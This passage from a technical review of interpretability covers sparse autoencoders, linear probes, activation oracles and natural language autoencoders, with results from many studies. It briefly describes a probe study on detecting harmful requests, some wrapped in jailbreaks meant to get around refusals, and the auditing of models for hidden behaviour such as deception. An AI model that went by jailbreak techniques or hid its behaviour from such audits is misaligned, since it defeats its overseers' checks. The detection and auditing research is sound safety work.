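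A small calculation shows what an SAE can do with a circle. Suppose that a concept can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has *n* evenly spaced directions around it. If only the nearest latent fires, the average error is

FVU = 1/2 − (*n*/4π) sin(2π/*n*)

If the two latents nearest a point both fire, they can reconstruct it exactly. The sum of their coefficients, to which an L1 penalty would apply, averages (*n*/π) tan(π/*n*) over all points.

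| Latents around the circle | FVU with one firing | Sum of coefficients with two firing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Four latents are enough to span the circle, but adding more always lowers the loss, by a smaller amount each time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same behaviour in trained SAEs. (A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as the circle.) On points from a circle, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each of which fired less often. A common curved concept could therefore take up latents that might otherwise have represented rare concepts. When only one latent fires, the error points in a different direction on each stretch of the circle, so it would mostly count as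 nonlinear error.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a shape: capture, in which a small fixed group of latents fires everywhere on the shape, and tiling, in which each latent covers one stretch of it. They trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes and varied how many latents could fire at once. Capture worked best with about four latents. With fewer, the SAE broke shapes into pieces and used the same latents for unrelated shapes. With many more, redundant latents fired together and each became less specific, which they call dilution.

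SAEs trained on real language models showed a diluted mixture of capture and tiling. The researchers suggest that this explains several known complaints about SAEs. Different training runs can cover the same shape with different latents, as in the experiment where SAEs agreed on a plane but not on the directions within it. Steering with one latent can push the activation off the shape. A label for one latent describes only one patch of the shape, so a reader may never infer the whole shape from it.

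They conclude that many negative findings result from a wrong assumption about single directions, rather than a failure of the SAEs. That is a fair description of what the reconstruction preserves, but it does not help someone who reads labels one at a time, because no label describes the shape.

The weekday circle may also be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved an activation along the curve in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. In tens of thousands of web text excerpts, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

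Positions between two days on the circle do not seem to encode the time of day, although the 2024 paper had reported that the circles represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found that adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the activation around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but a shift of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

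If weekdays are seven separate states, a dictionary with one latent per day describes them fairly well and loses only their order. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues saw the output change smoothly as they moved between days, but they did this at layer 19, and Gupta and colleagues also found smoother responses when they intervened late in the network. Temperature, age and colour could still be continuous. For any of these shapes, someone needs to check that the points between known examples mean anything before counting them as something a dictionary missed.

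### What a plain probe can find

For concepts with labelled data, a linear probe on the original activation shows how much information was available. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled the 113 classification tasks from the first section for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks include predicting whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a headline ran on the front page. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text, picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those latents. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the activation itself, using five standard methods including logistic regression.

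The researchers asked how much a careful practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the available methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and only then looked at its test score, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have overstated how well SAEs perform. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

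With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Including them did not improve the average score when data was scarce or one class was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes also did worse on mislabelled training data.

SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of tasks. On a set of 60 tasks, this rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while the ordinary methods could use only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods also had a good way of combining tokens.

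One latent identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Another identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search of the labels for Italy would have missed this latent and made the concept seem absent from the dictionary.

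In one case, a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences seemed to make mistakes on a standard grammar dataset, until the researchers noticed that many of these sentences were ungrammatical but mislabelled as grammatical. The combined vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on a quarter of a sample. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels, although logistic regression had also revealed the problem.

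In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one concept more closely, whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B has harmful intent. Their training set combined harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and some were made innocuous by an instruction such as to count the words in the text. A second test set of 3,850 examples used different sources, jailbreaks and instructions. The team expected a classifier built on a few meaningful latents to transfer to this set better than an ordinary probe, which might rely on accidental patterns.

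The ordinary probe generalized better than the sparse autoencoder latents. Its AUC was 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new set. No single latent fit even the training data well, and around 20 latents together were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new set.

The researchers also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction. This is the best test of lost information because the probe can use every latent at once. It scored 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar data and 0.048 below it on the new set. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the gap on the new set to 0.039. If rarity in the training text were the whole problem, the improvement would probably have been larger, although the short period of extra training might not have been enough.

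Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly, or the dictionary may lack some of their directions. The dictionary may also have had equally good latents for the accidental patterns. Discouraged by this result and similar findings elsewhere, they gave SAE research a lower priority.

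At OpenAI, however, Tillman and Mossing found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations in most of the monitoring tasks they studied, and that combining a probe with asking the model worked best. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a classifier only a mild advantage. Whether an SAE-based probe does worse than one on raw activations is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts the dictionary lacks. A reconstruction that does worse than the original activation is better evidence that something is missing.

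### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think they don't cover the main use of SAEs, which is finding concepts that answer a question such as "What concepts predict engagement on news headlines?" Detection, steering and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a subject) all start with a concept the researcher has already chosen.

One of their two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses from a collection of texts, such as headlines with the number of readers each attracted. Researchers turn each text into a single vector, train an SAE on the vectors, select the latents that predict the outcome, and label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

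The other example is tracing how a language model reaches an answer. Besides the rhyming couplet described earlier, Peng and colleagues discuss the sum 36 + 59. One active latent responded to sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, and another to results ending in 5, which together give 95. Few people would have guessed that the model splits the sum this way and trained probes for each part. The latents also had to be precise, since a "rabbit" latent that fired on all animals could not have shown that the model was planning a rhyme.

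They list several smaller successes as well:

- One study found that a larger version of the OLMo 2 model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would".
- Another found that human raters in a preference dataset tended to favour toxic replies and to mark down replies that stressed environmental sustainability.
- SAEs trained on protein models have suggested which features of a protein predict its stability under heat.

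They also admit that their argument will not persuade someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts, such as steering a model away from a particular behaviour.

The distinction is sound, and the failures above illustrate it. The "living room" latent is a poor detector in French but would still have suggested the right concept. Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful in this way when a latent for question marks led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. An ordinary probe might have used that difference without anyone noticing. Kantamneni and colleagues could make similar discoveries by running an ordinary probe over general text and reading its highest-scoring passages. However, such a probe points to only one broad pattern, whereas an SAE can point to many separate ones.

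### Concepts with no latent at all

The reply is much weaker for concepts that have no latent. As the first section noted, checking suggestions against the data does not help, because these concepts never appear among the suggestions. The successes that Peng and colleagues list cannot show how common such concepts are, because each one began with an existing latent. SAEs find more than topic models do, but that comparison does not measure how much both miss.

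Tests on known concepts therefore still matter for discovery, because they are the only available sample. Nobody chose the London boroughs because a latent had suggested them, and about 40% of the boroughs had no latent. The share of unknown concepts without a latent could be higher or lower, but there is little reason to expect it to be near zero, especially since concepts that nobody has thought of may well be rarer than boroughs.

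The headline example avoids most of the difficulties in this section. Its SAE is trained on the collection under study, so the relevant concepts are less likely to be rare in the training data. Each text has one vector, so no concept has to persist from token to token. Researchers can also check for missing concepts without knowing what they are, by testing whether the original vectors predict readers' interest much better than the discovered concepts do.

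Someone auditing a language model for hidden behaviour usually has none of these advantages. The dictionary is trained on general text and works token by token, and the auditor has no outcome to predict, because the behaviour is what they are trying to find. If a search of the labels turns up nothing, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the concept or the dictionary just has no latent for it.

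## Can a better dictionary remove these faults?

Since 2025 researchers have proposed several new kinds of dictionary, most aimed at splitting and absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) argues that these two faults come from a short-sighted training objective rather than from sparse dictionaries themselves. Its evidence on absorption is good. Missing concepts and reconstruction error, which matter more to someone looking for concepts they don't already know about, have changed much less.

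### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is one dictionary whose latents have a fixed order. The first group of latents must reconstruct the activation without any help from the rest. A larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In their largest experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. If *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the main part of the loss is

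loss = sum of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over all group sizes *m*

The toy model of absorption shows how this protects general latents. Suppose the first group contains only the parent latent, and the second contains the parent and child latents. Each group's loss also includes an L0 penalty λ.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the first group | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Error of the second group | 0 | 0 |
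| L0, summed over both groups | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the total loss for any λ above zero. Here it cuts the penalty by 0.10λ but adds 0.05 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.5. The error rises because the first group cannot represent the parent when the parent latent is silent.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the expected effect in artificial data and in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for each name, but its general latent for female words still fired on both.

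On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, and needed one latent per letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

*SAEBench* compares over 200 SAEs of seven types and extends the absorption test to all layers and to partial absorption. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of its eight measures at typical values of L0. However, four other types preserved the model's predictions better at an L0 below 100. Absorption grew with dictionary size in every type, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

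Two of those five wins are now weak evidence. They came from tests that remove a few latents and check whether one concept disappears while others remain. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The win on absorption is unaffected, but it comes from a test that uses first-letter concepts.

Tests on artificial data with known features provide some independent support. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka latents matched the true features better than those of four other designs, despite poor reconstruction. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that nesting doesn't ensure that two training runs, or two sparsity levels, will produce the same useful latents.

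### Narrow dictionaries mix features

The first group in a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries have a fault called hedging. When a feature has no latent, the latents for correlated features take on some of its direction, as *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows.

With the same parent and child but only one latent, an SAE whose latent points exactly along the parent's direction p has an expected squared error of 0.05. The best single direction is about 0.97p + 0.23c, where c is the child's direction, and it lowers the error to 0.038. The trained SAE came close to this, with a child component about a quarter the size of the parent's. But when the parent occurs alone, the mixed latent also adds about 0.22c to the reconstruction, even though the child is absent. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the child never occurs without the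 parent, so the mixture does not make the latent fire more often.

Hedging can occur whenever two features are correlated, even if there is no hierarchy between them. If the correlation is negative, the latent for one feature includes a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside an unmodified copy trained on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift as the new latents take over the mixed-in parts. Absorption should instead change the old latents' encoders. For Gemma 2 2B, the shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

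Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so changing the width cannot fix both. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, partly by trading it for hedging in its inner groups. *Feature Hedging* reports that reweighting the groups' losses gives a better balance, but both problems remain.

### Choosing L0

A badly chosen L0 also makes latents mix features, even when the dictionary has a latent for each one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a toy model with five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When another SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature that tended to occur with them.

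A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training will not settle on it from any starting point.

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity and preferring the SAE with the lower error. When L0 is too low, this method would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary. A small loss of reconstruction, like that of Matryoshka SAEs, is therefore not necessarily a defect.

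In the toy model, setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. The SAE still learned many correct latents, and lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training let it learn the right features. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered.

The researchers suggest choosing the L0 at which decoder directions overlap least, measured by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs. In the toy model, this method found the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 it selected matched the one with the best sparse probing results. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

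It is less clear that a real model has one correct L0. *SAEBench* found that lower values often gave more interpretable latents, but some tests of separating concepts gave better results with values above 400. Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupy more dimensions as a passage goes on, which also suggests that the right L0 varies from token to token. And the toy features were correlated but not nested, so even a well-chosen L0 might not remove absorption.

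### Building a tree into the dictionary

Matryoshka training encourages a hierarchy but does not record which latent belongs under which. In a Tree SAE, each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. Cao and colleagues train each level to reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it, which pushes parent and child directions to work together. They also periodically move dead latents to parents that need more children during training.

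They added the second condition because firing together is weak evidence of a hierarchy. For example, a latent for words like "today" and "morning" also fired faintly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so under a test based only on firing, party politics would count as a subcategory of time.

On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and they reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. But Tree SAEs had more dead latents, and some of their parent–child pairs were largely unrelated. The firing rule prevents a child from turning off its own parent, but it does not control how strongly the parent fires or stop a latent on another branch from absorbing one of the parent's cases.

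### Several parents

In a tree, each latent has only one parent, so "red triangle" cannot sit under both "red" and "triangle". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) allows a latent to have any number of parents. Its method chooses all of a latent's parents at once, and requires that the parents usually fire when the child does, that together they resemble the child's contribution, and that the child adds something they lack.

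The method then moves shared content from the child back to its parents. In the toy model, it splits the merged latent p + c, giving p to the parent latent and leaving c with the child. The reconstruction stays the same, but the parent latent fires again.

Applying this once to a finished SAE for Gemma 2 2B lowered absorption from 42% to 28%. It fell no further, possibly because the search for parents depends on parent and child firing together, which complete absorption prevents.

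Shen and colleagues also compared fully trained dictionaries on the same model. A link between latents counts as a "sound relation" if it held on new text, the child latent added something, and the labels made sense together.

| Dictionary | L0 | FVE | Absorption | Label score | Sound relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a graph added afterwards | 50 | 0.668 | 51% | 80% | 41% |
| Matryoshka, with a graph added afterwards | 50 | 0.680 | 13% | 81% | 25% |
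| Tree SAE | 41 | 0.663 | 5% | 75% | 19% |
| Graph SAE | 50 | 0.670 | 9% | 86% | 70% |

The graph SAE leads in the last column partly because the first two checks resemble the rules it uses to choose parents. Judged by the labels alone, 77% of its single-parent links made sense, compared with 69% for the standard SAE.

Shen and colleagues attribute the Tree SAE's low absorption partly to its lower L0. That is doubtful, since *SAEBench* found less absorption at higher L0.

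In a toy model with 24 features, the graph SAE recovered every set of parents. The standard SAE also recovered all 24 features, so the toy model tests whether a method can find relations between features, but not whether it can repair a damaged dictionary.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit changes the encoder. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. In the first section's worked example, an ordinary encoder would discard d₄ because its dot product with the activation is −1. After d₁'s contribution is subtracted, d₄'s dot product with the remainder is 0.8, so matching pursuit can still select it.

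*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced SAEs with this encoder and tested them on artificial hierarchies. According to Cao and colleagues, the SAEs recovered structure there that BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct. When Cao and colleagues tried them on real activations from GPT-2 Small, these SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the designs but did worse than plain TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting, and their latents were harder to interpret. *SynthSAEBench* also found that they had excellent reconstruction but poor latents on its artificial data.

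The parent–child example suggests why. When both features are present, the activation has a dot product of 1.41 with a unit-length latent for the merged direction, but only 1 with the parent latent. Matching pursuit therefore selects the merged latent first, which leaves no residual, so the parent latent does not activate. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue more generally that improving an encoder's accuracy does not show that its latents are the intended ones.

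### Do the learned hierarchies make sense?

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six types of SAE on image representations from three models. For most types, they built a hierarchy by linking latents that fire together, then used 500,000 other images to check, among other things, whether child latents were more specific than their parents and whether a parent fired strongly when its child did.

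Even ordinary TopK SAEs had latents that formed sensible groups, but most hierarchies were only about two levels deep. In the Matryoshka SAEs described above, which nest dictionary sizes, about 2 of some 1,000 latents in the hierarchy were at the third level or lower. A variant that nests sparsity levels instead had over 1,100 of 3,300 at those levels. One of its branches grouped birds with chickens, roosters and eggs, but also included angels. The design by Muchane and colleagues, which has a built-in hierarchy, made parent and child latents fire together reliably, but the children were no more specific than their parents.

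A weaker form of absorption also remained. When parent and child both fired, a stronger child activation often came with a weaker parent activation, much like the partial absorption in the toy model. Matryoshka training reduced complete absorption but not this weaker form. The test probably understates the problem because its hierarchy includes only pairs that fire together, which excludes any child that completely suppresses its parent.

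Matching-pursuit SAEs produced no hierarchy on CLIP, one of the three image models, because similar latents rarely fired together. Grandien and colleagues did not test Tree SAEs or graph SAEs, and hierarchies in language models could differ from those in image models.

### What stays missing

Some limits come from sparse dictionaries themselves. An ordinary ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that if activations outside a concept lie between activations that belong to it, no set of such latents firing together can pick out exactly that concept. Suppose a model represents temperature along a line. Any latent that fires on both extreme heat and extreme cold must also fire on mild weather. The dictionary can use one latent for heat and another for cold, but this splits the concept "extreme temperature",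 and no change to training can avoid the split.

Reconstruction error has hardly fallen. All four dictionaries in Shen and colleagues' table leave about a third of the variance unexplained, and matching pursuit reduces the error but makes the latents worse. The graph SAE searches the error for new features. It looks at tokens where a child latent and all its parents fire, and can add a latent if the errors there share a stable direction. Yet it explained 67.0% of the variance, compared with 66.8% for the standard SAE. Dorrell's theory predicts that the features left in the error occur fairly independently of those the dictionary has learned. If so, a search limited to known families of latents would miss many of them.

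At a fixed size, a dictionary that preserves general concepts may have fewer latents left for rare ones. In the base64 example, keeping the general latent takes three latents where two narrow ones would be enough. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which choosing specialised training text, or giving more weight to badly reconstructed examples, helped SAEs capture rare concepts. These methods can be combined with any of the designs above.

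None of these studies tests whether nested, tree-shaped or graph-shaped dictionaries have latents for abstract concepts, such as deception, that ordinary dictionaries lack, because their benchmarks cover only properties with reliable labels.

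## How does a language model turn an activation into a description?

Even a well-arranged dictionary covers only the concepts that have a latent. An activation decoder has no list of concepts and instead uses a language model that receives the activation as part of its prompt. An activation from the residual stream has as many coordinates as a token's embedding, so a researcher can replace the embedding with the activation.

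### Swapping an embedding for an activation

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target model, the one under study, on some text and save its activation at one token and one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the decoder with a placeholder token, such as a question mark, where the activation should go.
3. Replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation.
4. Let the decoder generate text as usual. Its attention layers carry information from the placeholder's position to the positions where it writes the answer.

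The decoder never receives the original text. Whatever it writes about that text has to come from the activation or from guesswork.

The decoder is usually a copy of the target model, so its later layers already process activations like the inserted one, but its early layers normally receive vectors close to plain embeddings. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) rescale each activation to a fixed length before inserting it. For open models, they recommend roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is much longer than a typical embedding. They suspect that a vector this long passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches the later layers, which can process it.

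Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, keep the placeholder's own vector *h* and add the activation *v* to it after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 200), then *h′* is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The formula rescales every activation to the length of the vector it is added to, whichever layer the activation came from. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the vector instead of adding to it, but training then inflated the vectors at the placeholder positions by a factor of 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second.

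Both methods discard the activation's original length, so the decoder gets the same input for two activations that point in the same direction, even if one is twice as long.

### From untrained to trained decoders

The earliest related method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, so its descriptions are single tokens. *Patchscopes* (2024) treats the logit lens as one case of a general method, in which the researcher picks a prompt, token position, model and layer to take the activation from, and another prompt, position, model and layer to insert it into. Like Patchscopes, SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) does not train the decoder. It also inserts activations into a prompt written to elicit an interpretation.

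The results are poor without training. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tests the approach on Qwen3-4B, using the average activation over a scientific document. Asking for the document's topic produced a reply that the document was empty. Prompting the model to continue the opening of a scientific abstract worked better, but the outputs contained only a weak trace of the topic, and 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition.

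In 2024 Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains the decoder on questions with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes each training example as an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes an instruction for the target model, such as "talk like a pirate", along with a question and answer about the resulting behaviour. The target model processes the instruction or the conversation that follows it, and the decoder learns to answer the question from the target model's activations. Training also removes the mismatch that hampers Patchscopes, because the decoder learns to take activations as input.

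The instruction already determines the answer, so nobody has to interpret an activation to produce this data. But this limits the training examples to information that researchers can deliberately encode in an activation.

### Training an activation oracle

Earlier LatentQA decoders had narrow jobs, such as describing SAE latents or reporting what a model assumed about its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a decoder that could answer any question about an activation, which they called an activation oracle. They trained it on a million examples of three kinds:

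| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction given to the target model |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? | The labels of seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before this? | The text itself |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The oracle receives activations from one token or several consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 50 tokens that came before or after, with no overlap between the two sets.

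Training on context prediction improved the oracle's performance on other tasks. When training was limited to 400,000 examples, a mixture with 60% context prediction did better on most tests than one with only system-prompt questions and classification. Training on the full million examples improved results further. However, context prediction also trains the oracle to recover nearby text, and the oracle may then answer other questions from the recovered text, which is called text inversion. To limit this, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle only one activation in two-thirds of the classification examples, because with activations from a whole passage it could often reconstruct the passage and classify the reconstructed text.

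The oracle is the target model plus a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Switching the adapter off turns the oracle back into the target model, so one copy can both produce the activations and be trained to interpret them. Training took little compute, 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. The activations came from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model, and the prompt specified which layer was being read.

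Later changes have brought smaller gains. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains the oracle on text that the target model wrote and tries to avoid questions that the oracle could answer through text inversion. Vagueness and hallucination fell by modest but statistically significant amounts.

An oracle can answer a question without new labelled data, but it shares some of a probe's drawbacks for discovery because someone still has to ask the question. In its post on the method, Anthropic calls oracles "not exhaustive" for this reason and notes that SAEs can, at least in principle, reveal things nobody thought to look for. An open-ended prompt helps a little, and Karvonen and colleagues sometimes just asked their oracle to describe what was happening in the text. The oracle is also not trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives a definite answer on little evidence.

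### The natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without needing questions or known answers. Its descriptions can't be graded directly, because nobody can look up what an activation encodes. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description instead counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two modified copies of the target model:

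- The verbalizer is a full copy. Its fixed prompt contains the activation and asks for four or five short passages describing it.
- The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the last step needs the map because the reconstructor's activation and the target activation tend to lie in different regions of the same space. The reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description, while the target came from reading the original text.

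In the small NLA of *VERS* (2026), for example, the verbalizer receives 2,048 numbers from layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and writes text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into 2,048 numbers.

Write *h* for an activation, *z* for the verbalizer's description of it and *R*(*z*) for the rebuilt vector. The loss and the score are

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. This is the same formula as for SAEs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. Most SAE scores use activations at their original lengths, so an NLA and an SAE with the same FVE have not necessarily preserved equal amounts of information.

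When the verbalizer and reconstructor both began as plain copies of the target model, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, using supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

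Claude reads only the text, not the activation, so its descriptions are guesses about what the model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The format of Claude's descriptions, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the rest of training.

**Joint training.** The two halves then train together on new activations, without Claude's descriptions. The reconstructor learns by regression, with each step adjusting its weights to bring *R*(*z*) closer to *h*. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it samples, and the choice of a word does not vary smoothly with the weights, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error more likely.

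Nothing in the loss requires readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty to the verbalizer's training:

β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

The KL divergence grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it learned in the warm start, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the text fluent but does not measure whether the text is true.

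The paper evaluates NLAs on three Claude models, and their final FVE was 0.6–0.8. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

An NLA normally reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, plus a learned weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilt only one layer. These changes, together with a short final phase that rewarded accurate claims, improved most of their test scores.

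### One activation through one training step

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example text about a political purge in sixteenth-century Korea. The text ends partway through a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Suppose a training step includes the activation at this last token. The errors below are invented, but the calculation is the usual one.

The target model reads the text, and the researchers save the activation and scale it to length 1. The verbalizer receives it and writes four descriptions. The reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and the squared distance from the original activation gives the error. The reward is minus the logarithm of the error. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

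| Main content of the description | Squared error | Reward | Reward relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean court history, breaks off in "Jos" | 0.20 | 1.61 | +1.21 |
| Korean court history, names a king who is not in the text | 0.25 | 1.39 | +0.46 |
| Chinese court history | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.15 |
| A recipe | 0.45 | 0.80 | −1.52 |

The verbalizer's update makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last two less likely, subject to the KL penalty. At the same time, the reconstructor takes one regression step on all four descriptions, including the recipe, with the original activation as the target. If always guessing the mean activation would give an error of 0.75, the average error of 0.30 corresponds to an FVE of 0.60.

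The description with the wrong king still gets a positive score because it beats the group's average. Training compares vectors and never checks a description's claims against the text, so descriptions can contain confabulations. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

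### An independent version

Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. His decoder and encoder, which correspond to the verbalizer and reconstructor, are both LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B. The warm start uses about 50,000 examples of LatentQA and token prediction instead of summaries by Claude. Over the next 4,000 reinforcement learning steps, the decoder writes four descriptions of up to 128 tokens for each activation. The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, which reached about 0.8.

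The descriptions often captured the general situation but got details wrong. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions were still specific enough to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle worked, since a description can be distinctive without being accurate.

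His results suggest that the general approach does not depend on Claude's summaries or a very large model. They also make it less likely that the wrong details come only from Claude's guesses in the warm start.

### A few atoms or a page of text

An SAE and an NLA both force an activation through a bottleneck and try to rebuild it, but the bottlenecks are very different:

| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
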